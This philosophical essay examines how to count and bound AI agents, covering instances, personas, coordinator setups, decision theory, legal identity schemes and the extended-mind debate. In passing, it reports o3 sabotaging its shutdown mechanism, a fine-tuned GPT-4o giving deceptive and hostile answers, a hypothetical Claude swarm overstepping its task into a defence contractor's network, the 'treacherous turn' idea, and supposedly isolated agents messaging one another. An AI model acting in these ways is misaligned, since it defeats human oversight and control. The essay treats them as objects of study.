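At the centre of most current systems is a language model, a program that predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Training sets its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine those predictions. Each running copy also has a *context*, which is the text it is working from. Software around the model, called a *scaffold*, can give it memory and tools and start more copies. "The agent" could refer to any of these:

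| Candidate | What it includes | When two conversations belong to the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights and the program that uses them | They use the same weights |
| Physical instance | One piece of hardware running the model | They run on the same hardware |
| Instance, or virtual instance | One model's work on one conversation, wherever it runs | Never |
| Thread | One conversation, even if the model changes partway through | Never |
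| Persona | A character with stable values and traits | On one view, if the same character appears in both |
| Model with scaffold | The model, its instructions, memory and tools | They share a memory |
| Coordinator with subordinates | One instance and the instances it starts | One started the other, or a third started both |

Engineers use the word "agent" in another sense. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, surveys 22 systems and identifies an agent mainly by its prompt, the text that tells the model how to behave and what to do, so someone could replace the model and still have the same agent. Agents that coordinate subordinate agents are already ordinary products. Weber finds that the coding agents of four major providers share one design, in which a model reasons, uses a tool, looks at the result and can pass work to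 subordinate agents.

### What a user talks to

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), uses the term quasi-agent for what a user talks to in a conversation. A quasi-agent behaves as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his five requirements for it. It should process the user's messages and produce the replies itself, last through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires, have the ones it appears to have, and be a single unified system.

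The model is not the agent a user talks to, because it is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. The hardware is not the agent either, because a provider may process a user's first message in New York, the second in Texas and the third in California, and one chip can serve many users at once.

An instance is a better candidate for the agent. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it to an online shopping cart, which may exist on computers around the world but still holds whatever the customer put in it. However, Weber notes that a chat product may contain several models and route each message to one of them. If each model's share of the conversation were a separate instance, a user could talk to several instances in one conversation without noticing. Chalmers therefore prefers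 the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks it is futile to search for where the interlocutor physically exists, and that philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. Dismissing the search seems too strong, since the number of interlocutors depends on which candidate is chosen. The question about quasi-beliefs matters less here, because the definition of an agent doesn't depend on the answer.

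### Stored numbers and the transcript

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the interlocutor that seems to persist through a conversation with a language model is an illusion. The model makes a new pass through its weights for each token, and in his view only the transcript and the weights connect one pass to the next.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores lists of numbers for every token it processes and uses them to predict later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than the leading models, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier tokens, and each link carries 128 numbers.

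These links can carry something like a plan. In a study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude had to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it". Before Claude began the line, the researchers detected a representation of "rabbit", which then steered the line towards that word. If a provider switched models after the first two words, the new model would receive those words but not the stored plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count a change of model as a change from one mind to another, and prefer the instance to the thread.

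The quantity of stored numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model calculates them from the transcript and its weights. By the data-processing inequality, they can't contain information that the transcript and weights lack. When a conversation moves to another server running the same model, providers usually rebuild the numbers from the transcript, with almost the same result.

An intervention gives better evidence. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into describing itself as conscious, and changed some of the model's stored numbers while leaving the transcript the same. They then asked each version ten times who it was. The original always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered version always called itself a "language model". This shows that the stored numbers affect what the model says next, although someone who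 only watched the conversation could predict it equally well without them.

### Personas

The drift in that conversation was a change of *persona*, a stable character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Beckmann and Butlin argue that personas are serious candidates for what we should count, based on three findings about how models produce them.

First, researchers have found *persona vectors*, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Pushing the activity along one of them changes the model's behaviour on almost any subject. The discovery began with an accident, when Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began to give hostile, violent or deceptive answers to half of their evaluation questions. Versions trained on secure code gave no such answers. Other researchers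 traced the change to a shift along an "evil" direction, and could suppress the behaviour by pushing the activity back.

Second, a few directions in a model's activity account for much of the variation between the roles it plays. Christina Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, including librarian and demon. In one model, whose activity has about 4,000 dimensions, four directions accounted for 70 per cent of that variation. In the other two, 8 and 19 directions accounted for the same share.

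Third, though this is less certain, a model may have separate regions that it tends to fall into and stay in, such as a helpful assistant and the evil character. Training it on bad medical advice or on risky sports advice leads it to much the same region, and once a conversation has reached the evil region, it is hard to steer back.

Counting personas requires gaps between these regions, just as Simon's method requires a gap between strong and weak links. The evidence for gaps is weak. It shows that a model tends to move toward some regions, but the characters in between could still vary continuously. The study of 275 roles also used fairly small models.

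If the regions are real, they support two more ways of counting. On the *instance-persona* view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. On the *model-persona* view, a mind is the machinery that produces a persona, wherever and however often it runs. Suppose 1,000 conversations all use the same model throughout and start with the assistant persona, and 30 of them drift once into a character called Aura. Counting instances gives 1,000 minds, the instance-persona view gives 1,030, the model-persona view gives 2, and counting models gives 1.

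Those who count instances can point to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People said he was no longer Gage, but people usually regard him as one person who changed. Like Gage, Aura keeps the memories from before the change, because the stored numbers from earlier in the conversation are still available. If Aura is a new mind, those memories are of another mind's past.

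The model-persona view has the opposite problem. It treats separate Auras as one mind, although no memory connects them. If two users told their Auras contradictory things about the news, that mind would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin reply with the example of a user who loses her account and later coaxes Aura back in a new conversation. It would be natural for her to feel she had recovered the same character.

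They conclude that nobody can yet dismiss either the persona view or the instance view. A persona is clearly useful for prediction, since knowing that a conversation has reached the evil region helps to forecast the next reply. But judged by causal distance, a persona spread over many conversations is a poor candidate for a single agent, because a user can insult Aura for an hour in one conversation without affecting Aura in the others.

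### Does the agent stay the same?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, tried to measure how well an agent built from a prompt keeps its identity. They proposed five scores, each between 0 and 1:

- *identifiability*: the share of fresh starts from one prompt that produce roughly the expected name and role
- *continuity*: the share of correct answers to questions about earlier parts of the session, such as an ID number from three turns before
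- *consistency*: how often answers to reworded versions of a question agree
- *persistence*: how little the agent's account of itself and its goals changes between sessions
- *recovery*: how far corrections bring it back after something has pushed it off course

The recovery score is

R = 1 − d(corrected, original) / d(drifted, original)

where d is the distance between two descriptions. An agent that drifts 0.4 away from its original description and returns to within 0.1 scores 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75.

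Perrier and Bennett ran five experiments on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Consistency scored 1 in four experiments, continuity and persistence each did in three, and recovery did in only one. All other scores were 0, including identifiability in all five experiments.

The agent may still have had an identity despite these scores. Perrier and Bennett say that a less strict threshold might raise the identifiability score. The persistence score divides each change by the largest change observed. With only two sessions, any noticeable change is also the largest, so a slightly reworded description and a complete change of goals both score about 0.

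The link between persistence and performance was also unclear. In one experiment the agent had perfect persistence with and without a memory retrieval system, but it planned better without the system. These tests assume that the agent is whatever the prompt creates. They measure whether that agent stays the same, which doesn't settle where it ends.

### One coordinator and three subordinates

The example of a firm that has 300 invoices to check shows what the boundary tests add. One instance of a language model, the coordinator, starts three others, A, B and C, and gives each a prompt with 100 invoices. All four use the same weights but have separate contexts. After the start, they communicate only through a shared file that they can all read and edit.

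The prompts connect instances A and B at the start, and the file connects them afterwards. The outside world could be a third channel. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats separate instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect something shared, such as a user's bank account. If A emails a supplier and the supplier then corrects an invoice on B's list, A has affected B without using the file. The weights are not a channel, because nothing A does while checking invoices changes them.

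The file carries little information compared with what each instance processes internally. If B's context is 50,000 tokens long and includes one 20-token note from A, then 0.04 per cent of that context came from A. Each instance therefore counts as a unit under Simon's comparison of couplings. But the note could be an instruction such as "ignore every invoice from this supplier", which would matter more than thousands of other tokens.

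Each instance's boundary screens it from the others if the observer knows the model's weights. With those and a full record of what A has received, she would learn nothing more about A's next step from B's context. If she doesn't know the weights, the test can wrongly indicate a link between the instances. Suppose the firm uses one of two versions of the model, with equal probability. Faced with a certain doubtful invoice, the first version reports an error nine times in ten and the second one time in ten. If A and B both see that invoice and never communicate, they agree 82 per cent of the time and their answers share 0.32 bits of information, which falls to 0 once the observer knows the version.

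Self-prediction favours the group of four instances over A alone. Suppose the coordinator repeatedly chooses A's next check from eight kinds, each equally often. An observer who sees only A is missing 3 bits of information about each choice, while one who sees all four instances can already read the choice in the coordinator's context. However, enlarging a candidate never lowers its self-prediction, so this alone is a poor reason to prefer the group.

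An experimenter can intervene on saved copies of the whole system, but the instances' output is partly random, so she has to repeat each run many times or fix the random numbers.

| Change made by hand | Effect on A | Effect on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Edit A's context while nobody can change the file | Behaves differently | None |
| Edit A's context while the file is open | Behaves differently | Only if they read what A writes |
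| Run A on a different model | Behaves differently | Only if they read what A writes |
| Alter the weights that all four use | Behaves differently | All behave differently |

The first three rows suggest four loosely connected systems. The last row makes the four look like one system, but changing the weights would also change every other conversation that uses them, including those of strangers. Shared weights therefore can't be what makes these four a team.

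The remaining test is whether anything inside the boundary adapts when the effects of its actions change. Suppose one invoice in ten contains an error, so the team should find 30 errors. The experimenter then changes the effect of A's work by making the file silently delete whatever A enters. The total drops to 20, and the system might respond in at least three ways.

If A checks the file and finds its entries missing, it may send its findings another way, such as in a message to the firm's accountant, and A itself then passes the test. If A never checks, the coordinator may notice the low total and divide A's invoices between B and C. A then behaves like a broken tool, and the coordinator is the one adapting, using the others as its means. If the coordinator doesn't notice either, the total stays at 20 until the developers retrain the model or rewrite the prompts. Kenton and colleagues would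 then count the training and design process as part of the agent, as they did with the thermostat.

The number of agents also depends on what each instance is trying to maximise. If all four instances work towards the team's total, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm assigns their decisions to one agent. If each subordinate instead tries to maximise its own total, the algorithm treats them as separate agents, much as it did the actor and the critic in a single learning program. A developer could change the result by rewriting one sentence of a prompt.

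For most purposes, it seems better to treat the group as the agent when predicting whether the invoices will get checked, and the single instance as the agent when predicting what A will write next.

### Copies that agree without communicating

Suppose A and B receive the same prompt and never exchange a message. They will still tend to give the same answer because each computes the same function from the same input, just as two calculators both show 56 for 7 × 8. Different contexts and random choices of words make the match less exact.

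A causal test still separates A and B. If an experimenter overwrites A's answer, B's answer doesn't change. Doubrovinski's proof about exact copies relies on this fact.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, groups copies of an agent together when they make a choice. Under this theory, an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of the function it is computing, everywhere that function runs, whereas under causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, it should consider only the effects of its own act.

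Suppose A and B each choose how fast to send requests to a price database, and each wants to check as many of its own invoices as possible. If both go slowly, each checks 10 a minute. If only one goes fast, it checks 12 and the other checks 4. If both go fast, the database overloads and each checks 6.

Under causal decision theory, A should go fast, because that gains it two invoices whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 6. According to functional decision theory, A should go slowly if both are running the same function on the same input, because they will then choose alike and can only get 10 each or 6 each.

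The advice depends on the probability, q, that A and B are running the same function. Suppose that if they aren't, B is equally likely to go fast or slowly. A's expected rate is then 7 + 3q invoices a minute if it goes slowly and 9 − 3q if it goes fast, so going slowly is better if q is more than one third.

The causal test and functional decision theory give different answers because they involve different changes. In the causal test, the experimenter changes one answer after A has produced it. Functional decision theory is about what would happen if the calculation itself had a different result, which would appear wherever the calculation takes place. In the invoice system, altering the shared weights comes closest to changing the calculation, and it did change all four instances.

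A and B still want different things, since each cares about its own invoices, so this kind of grouping doesn't make them one agent in every respect. The grouping can also vary from one decision to the next. If A's context includes an urgent deadline and B's doesn't, the two may compute different answers about speed but the same answer about whether 7 × 8 is 56. The grouping can also include an instance at another firm that faces exactly A's choice, while leaving out the coordinator on A's own team, which faces a different one.

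### Counting AIs by their goals

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) considers how to count AI systems for legal purposes. In its hypothetical example, set in 2030, a user lets Claude speed up his home internet. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap models to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the new connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. Some of the models no longer exist, and the one that authorised the connection is a version of Claude that nobody claims.

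The law would need two kinds of identification for AI systems. *Thin identity* connects each action of an AI to a human who may have to answer for it. *Thick identity* sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish those units directly. Arbel and colleagues think thin identity will not be enough, because even a careful user often can't foresee or prevent what an AI does. Similarly, fining an employer would do little to deter an employee who commits a crime for his own reasons.

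A penalty works only if it gets in the way of the goals that led to the offence. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is happy as long as *either* of them gets what she wants. Anna would then willingly take the punishment while Betty carried on, so the law would have to treat them as one agent and punish both. The number of agents therefore depends on the twins' goals, even though they have two bodies in both cases.

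The same reasoning applies to copies of an AI. They share a goal if each wants the user to get help, no matter which copy gives it, but they have different goals if each wants to be the one that helps, even though the same words describe those goals. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which the model o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said the computer held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. They may be right, but the prompt also said the model would never run again, which could have had the same effect on a model that cared only about its own run.

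An AI's goals are difficult to identify from the outside. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, and a swarm may mix models from several companies. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a legal arrangement that would encourage AIs with the same goals to group themselves, instead of asking a court to work out what the goals are.

The proposed *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, would be a legal person that, like an ordinary company, could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Humans would own it under their real names, and AIs would run it. One or more AIs would hold a secret digital key that controls everything the A-corp owns, and could issue limited permissions, called tokens, to others. In the invoice system, the coordinator might hold the key and give A a token to read the firm's records and C a token to spend up to $100. If C spent the money badly, an investigator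 could trace the token to the coordinator, the A-corp and its owner without having to decide whether C was an agent.

This would solve the problem of thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on AIs' need for money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. An AI that shared its key with others whose goals were different could lose both, so it would have a reason to choose its partners carefully. A-corps that chose badly would tend to run out of money. The surviving A-corps should be groups that act together for a coherent set of goals and avoid breaking the law because fines would reduce their resources.

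One objection is that punishing AIs makes no sense because they are only tools. Arbel and colleagues answer that an AI planning an event makes many decisions that no human approved, and changes its plans when costs change. Incentives can influence such a system whether or not it is conscious. This standard is the same as the adaptation test. It is reasonable, but some subordinate instances would fail it.

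Another worry is that AIs would create a new A-corp for every task and leave each one with nothing to seize. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding A-corps to prevent this, and point out that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But ordinary firms use subsidiaries to limit what they can lose, and an A-corp with $5,000 can lose no more to a fine of $100,000 than to one of $5,000. Arbel and colleagues would generally keep limited liability. They accept, though, that courts should sometimes make owners pay, for example if an A-corp has too little capital, and that experience might justify going further.

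Selection also works slowly, so an A-corp with badly matched members might do a lot of damage before it went bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues also discuss a "treacherous turn", in which an AI obeys the rules only until it is strong enough to ignore them. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly for crime.

The law would also partly determine the A-corp's boundary. Anything an AI did with the A-corp's credentials would count as the A-corp's act, apparently even if the AI had stolen them. This rule would give the A-corp a good reason to protect its credentials, but while a thief held them, the legal boundary would include an agent working against everything else inside it.

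### IDs for instances

Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system an ID, which consists of a unique identifier and linked information such as safety test results or a record of earlier incidents. For this purpose, an instance is roughly one chat session, and regenerating a reply creates a new instance. They compare the ID to the number on an aircraft's tail, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

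An instance's ID could also list the instances that started it and those it has started. An AI told to run a political influence campaign might create a separate instance for each voter it targeted, and an investigator could use the IDs to trace any of these back to the first. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs would let an operator act against the particular instance causing harm.

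IDs and A-corps divide the same system differently. The four instances checking invoices would have four IDs but might belong to one A-corp. The IDs would record what each instance did but not which instances share goals, so they help determine thin identity but not thick identity. They would also require less legal change, since the companies that run AI systems could start issuing them without a new kind of legal person.

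Chan and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in giving IDs to AI instances. An attacker could attach a genuine ID to a different instance unless the system verified the match, and users could lend IDs to one another. People who run models on their own computers may have no reason to use IDs. Records of what an instance has done could also reveal a lot about its user.

Instances with different IDs may also be less separate than they appear. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. A record of which instance started which would not show messages between two instances if neither had started the other. To find those messages, an investigator would need logs of what each instance read and wrote, including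 in places where nobody expected them to communicate.

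## Whether an agent has one correct boundary

Biologists disagree about where some organisms end, and judges disagree about where some firms end, often because they want the answer for different purposes. These disagreements leave open whether there is also a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's purpose.

Realists about a single boundary think each agent has exactly one, and that any test that puts it elsewhere is wrong. The strict form of integrated information theory is an example, because it keeps only the candidate with the highest Φ. Pluralists think many boundaries are real and can be nested or overlap. In their view, an investigator picks the boundary that matters for her question but doesn't create it. Defenders of frame dependence think a boundary belongs to a description of the world, so there is no boundary to find until someone has chosen the variables and standards.

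Pluralism and frame dependence are easy to confuse because both let purposes influence which boundary an investigator uses. A pluralist can say that cell membranes kept poisons out long before anyone wanted to describe them. A defender of frame dependence will answer that even this claim relies on a description of what counts as a cell or a poison.

Much of the argument has been about where a human mind ends.

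### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he always carries a notebook and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

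If we say Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, every explanation of his behaviour needs an extra step about the notebook. Nobody adds a step about memory when explaining what Inga does. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so a difference outside the body is enough to change what he does.

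The notebook is imaginary, but people do use their surroundings to think. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds mentally and about 300 by pressing a button, including the time to choose the button. They found that players often turn a shape with the button to see whether it will fit, not just to put it in place.

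On this view, only some of the things a person uses become part of her mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without checking it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this is necessary. A guidebook he consulted once would not qualify. They allow that some cases in between may have no definite answer, or one that varies with the context, but they consider Otto's case clear.

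"The Extended Mind" concludes that Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook to remember things, extends into the notebook, and that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, a nurse who threw the notebook away would have done something closer to injuring Otto than to losing his property.

### Is the notebook a part or only a tool?

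Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, accept that the skull has no special importance and that thinking could in principle take place partly outside it, but they deny that it ever does. Their main reason is that the ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because people have agreed on what such marks mean, whereas Inga's memory doesn't get its meaning from any convention. They also point out that Otto has to use movement and vision to find and read a page, while Inga doesn't.

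In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse supporters of the extended mind of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. A nerve makes a muscle contract but isn't part of the muscle. They joke that, by the same reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician is using it.

The warning about nerves and muscles is right, and it applies to any boundary drawn by the strength of interactions alone. The joke is less convincing, because no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, and the mathematician's neurons are still parts of her. The relevant question is whether the whole system of person and notebook has the belief.

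The argument about meaning is harder to answer. One reply, *The holy grail of cognitivism*, objects that Adams and Aizawa have no theory of how brain states get their meaning. Without one, it is hard to rule out that something in a notebook could get its meaning in the same way. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no settled account of what makes a process cognitive, and they claim to offer only some necessary conditions.

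Even if they are right about thinking, it doesn't follow that an agent has one boundary. They accept that some spiders digest their prey partly outside their bodies, by injecting it with enzymes and sucking out the result. Such a spider's digestion would then extend further than its thinking. Anyone who wants one boundary for the whole spider has to decide which process should set it.

### A boundary around the brain

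Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain*, tries to settle the question with a theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive and reduces its errors by changing its predictions or by acting. He calls the brain *self-evidencing* because its model of the world explains its signals, and those signals are the evidence for the model. In a standard example of self-evidencing, a galaxy's movement away from us explains why its light looks redder, and the redness is our evidence for the movement.

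Hohwy concludes that a boundary separates the brain from everything it can only infer from the signals it receives, including the rest of the body. In his view, the mind starts where the senses deliver their signals and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain's predictions about movement arrive. He identifies this boundary with a Markov blanket, the set of variables that screens the inside from the outside. In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017), he adds that an evil demon who produced the same signals could completely deceive a person about whether she had an arm.

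The demon example shows that the brain's evidence has a limit, but other systems have such limits too. Forged invoices could deceive a firm's whole accounts department. So the argument doesn't show that the limit around the brain is the only one, or the one that matters for every purpose.

Hohwy also objects to counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind. If it were, it would be both something Otto's brain has to infer things about and part of the system doing the inferring. One person would then contain two overlapping agents, each with its own evidence, which Hohwy considers unattractive. He thinks the system that best reduces its errors over the long run is most likely the ordinary organism.

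### Many blankets, and blankets that move

In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark accepts that minds have boundaries but denies that any one boundary is privileged. A human body contains cells with their own Markov blankets, organs made of those cells, and colonies of bacteria. Which of these we focus on depends on what we want to explain.

He argues that a notebook can be part of a system that makes predictions without making any itself. Some birds swallow stones to grind their food, and the stones help keep the bird alive although they do nothing by themselves. He also imagines aliens whose brains store some memories as fixed pictures. We would count those pictures as part of an alien's mind, so he sees no reason to exclude a notebook merely because it is inert and outside the skull.

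Clark addresses the two overlapping agents by comparing the notebook to a pair of spectacles. Spectacles help determine what evidence reaches their wearer, but if she loses them, they become another object she has to look for. He therefore thinks an agent is a process that keeps rebuilding its boundaries. For example, a caterpillar that crawls and eats leaves becomes a butterfly that flies and drinks nectar. The animal survives this change even though no single arrangement of Markov blankets lasts through it.

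The caterpillar is good evidence that an agent's boundary can change over time. It is weaker evidence for pluralism, because an animal could have a different boundary at each stage of its life but only one at a time.

The blanket test better supports the view that an agent has several boundaries at once. If the notebook affects Otto's brain only through his senses, anyone with a full record of his sensory signals would learn nothing more about his brain from the notebook, so the boundary around the brain passes. A larger boundary that includes the notebook passes too. The rest of the world can affect this larger system only through Otto's senses or the surface of the notebook, for instance if rain smudges the ink, so anyone with a full record of both would learn nothing more about the system from the rest of the world. Since both boundaries pass, the test can't settle the dispute between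 Hohwy and Clark.

Fabry, in *Transcending the evidentiary boundary*, likewise denies that the prediction theory requires the mind to be entirely in the brain. Hohwy, though, has continued to develop his view. In his 2026 book *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, he defines an agent as something that self-evidences, meaning that it seeks out evidence for its own model of itself and the world.

### Mistaking a tool for an edge

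In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) argue that disputes like this one often rest on confusing two uses of the term "Markov blanket". A *Pearl blanket* is a tool for working out which variables a statistician can ignore. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a physical boundary between an agent and its surroundings.

Mr Jones's garden shows how a Markov blanket differs from a physical surface. The sprinkler's blanket includes the rain because the rain can give an observer information about the sprinkler, even though it isn't part of the sprinkler's outer surface.

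Bruineberg and colleagues connect this to a distinction between inference *with* a model and inference *within* a model. A scientist who uses a blanket to simplify her calculations is making inferences with a model. Inference within a model treats the modelled system as making inferences itself, across a boundary of its own. Only inference within a model could show where an agent really ends, and they argue that it needs extra philosophical premises, perhaps that the variables in the model correspond to real parts of the world. The success of the mathematics can't establish such a premise.

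Friston's own remarks in *The Physics of 'As If'* give this charge some support. He writes that a brain's activity looks "as if" the brain were making inferences, and that this is a mathematical equivalence open to several interpretations. If so, we can't determine from the equations alone which interpretation is true.

The journal published many commentaries on the paper, and one commentator replied that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to pick out a single boundary. Finding one in a particular case takes extra assumptions, but the commentator argued that these aren't arbitrary and that needing them doesn't make the theory merely a useful instrument. This is a strong reply. The laws of motion don't determine which rocks belong to a particular asteroid either. An astronomer has to add information about the case, but her description doesn't create the asteroid. If the reply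 is right, though, a blanket by itself won't settle where a mind ends.

Another commentary went further than Bruineberg and colleagues, arguing that blankets matter for cognition mainly as part of an agent's own model of how it interacts with the world. Someone who sees a light come on can infer that another person is home, but not if she has just pressed the switch herself. She has to treat her own action as coming from outside the system she is trying to understand. For a second agent, however, her action is another event in the world. The commentators therefore concluded that where a system ends is a modelling choice that depends on the modeller's goal.

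That conclusion seems too strong. The two people do have to model the light differently, but they can agree on who pressed the switch. A fact can matter differently to each observer without depending on either one's goals.

### Four choices behind every verdict

Abel and colleagues make the broadest case for frame dependence. They start with four conditions for agency, based on the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each one requires a choice.

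1. **A boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it.
2. **Being the source of its actions.** Whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables it includes.
3. **Having a goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. In research that tries to work out goals from behaviour, a reward that is always zero fits everything a system could do, because every action then does equally well. Some further principle has to exclude such goals.
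4. **Adapting.** A fixed rule may give different outputs for different inputs. It is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Once a boundary is chosen, a system is an agent only if it meets the last three conditions. Abel and colleagues conclude that any judgement about whether it is an agent depends on the choice of boundary and on the choices made in applying those three conditions. For example, someone who is certain where a thermostat ends still has to decide what counts as a goal.

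The argument shows that the choices are unavoidable, but not that they always affect the result. For two of the conditions, being the source of action and adapting, the claim is only that some or many systems get different verdicts under different choices. A healthy adult might count as an agent under every reasonable choice, and a stone under none. Dependence on a frame would then matter little in practice for either, though it could still matter for thermostats.

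In physics, a measurement made in one frame of reference can be converted to another, and some facts are the same in every frame. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train moving at 100, her speed is 5 for someone on the train and 105 for someone beside the track. Each observer can convert one figure into the other, and both agree about whether she bumps into the guard. Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined their frames mathematically, so there is no similar rule for converting a judgement about agency from one frame to another, and no list of what would be the same in every frame.

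They mention, but don't develop, the option of choosing the frame that predicts or explains best. This would extend Dennett's intentional stance.

### Patterns that are there to find

Adams and Aizawa see a problem with making agency depend on usefulness to an observer. Suppose Mike has beliefs only because Ike finds it useful to treat him as having them. Ike then needs beliefs of his own, and if those depend on a third person, the explanation never ends. If instead something about Mike makes Ike's approach work, the important fact is about Mike.

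Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* develops a view close to that alternative. He argues that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every detail, whether or not anyone has found that description. Such a description can be useful even if it contains mistakes.

Suppose a picture of black and white bars consists of 900 dots, and a faulty printer gets one dot in ten wrong. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars might take 20 bits and correcting the errors about 422 more, for a total of 442. If the printer got half the dots wrong at random, the corrections alone would take 900 bits, so the bars would no longer be a real pattern in the data.

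Dennett also used the Game of Life. A glider in an otherwise empty grid of 100 by 100 squares takes 10,000 bits to record square by square. Its position, shape and direction take only about 17 bits, and are enough to predict where it will go. The glider is therefore a real pattern, even though the rules of the game apply only to single squares.

On Dennett's view, we can be more confident that the glider exists than that it has one real boundary. Beer's boundary includes the neighbouring "off" squares, but someone who only wanted to predict the glider's path could draw the boundary around the five "on" squares and do just as well.

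Two descriptions can also be equally good. Suppose another description of the dots takes 184 bits and gets one dot in twenty wrong. Correcting those errors takes about 258 bits, so the total is again 442. One observer may prefer the simpler description and another the more accurate one. Dennett accepted that in some cases like this there is no deeper fact about which pattern is really there.

### Being wrong about a boundary

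Any acceptable position has to allow for mistakes about boundaries. For example, anyone who assumed that the AI agents METR investigated were isolated was wrong, because messages could pass between them.

A realist about a single boundary can easily explain this by saying that the agents' real boundaries were not where people thought. She has more difficulty explaining why careful investigators who know all the same facts about Otto still disagree about him. She has to say that at least one side is wrong and explain what evidence would show it.

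For a pluralist, each AI agent may have had a real boundary, and the mistake was to think that it blocked messages. But if every collection of variables has some blanket, a pluralist who calls every blanket a real boundary could almost never be wrong. Even Pearson's empty circles passed the blanket test. A pluralist therefore needs to require more than screening before she calls something the boundary of an agent.

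A defender of frame dependence can also explain the mistake if the frame includes the messages, because whether there was a leak is a matter of fact once the variables and the standard for isolation are fixed. But the choice of frame is not arbitrary. A frame that left out the messages would show no leak, and it would be worse for anyone who wants to stop the agents from coordinating, because it would lead to false predictions about what they will do together.

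The same is true of Otto. Suppose an observer knows that Otto is about to walk to one of eight streets and that the street is written in his notebook. If the boundary is at his skin, the notebook adds 3 bits about where he will go, so his non-closure is 3 bits. If the boundary includes the notebook, his non-closure is 0. If the boundary includes his hat instead, his non-closure is still 3 bits. This alone doesn't prove that the notebook is part of him, since non-closure can also fall when we include things that merely influence a system. But a doctor choosing a dose of sedative needs to know about Otto's body and can ignore the notebook.

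Including the notebook therefore helps explain his walk, and excluding it helps choose the dose, but including the hat helps with neither. So where to draw the boundary can depend on the purpose, but some boundaries are still worse than others.

People can still disagree about a boundary's purpose. A firm might put its debts in a separate company so that its suppliers can't collect them, and the boundary might serve that purpose very well. The suppliers would object to the purpose itself, and measuring where the firm ends couldn't settle that dispute.
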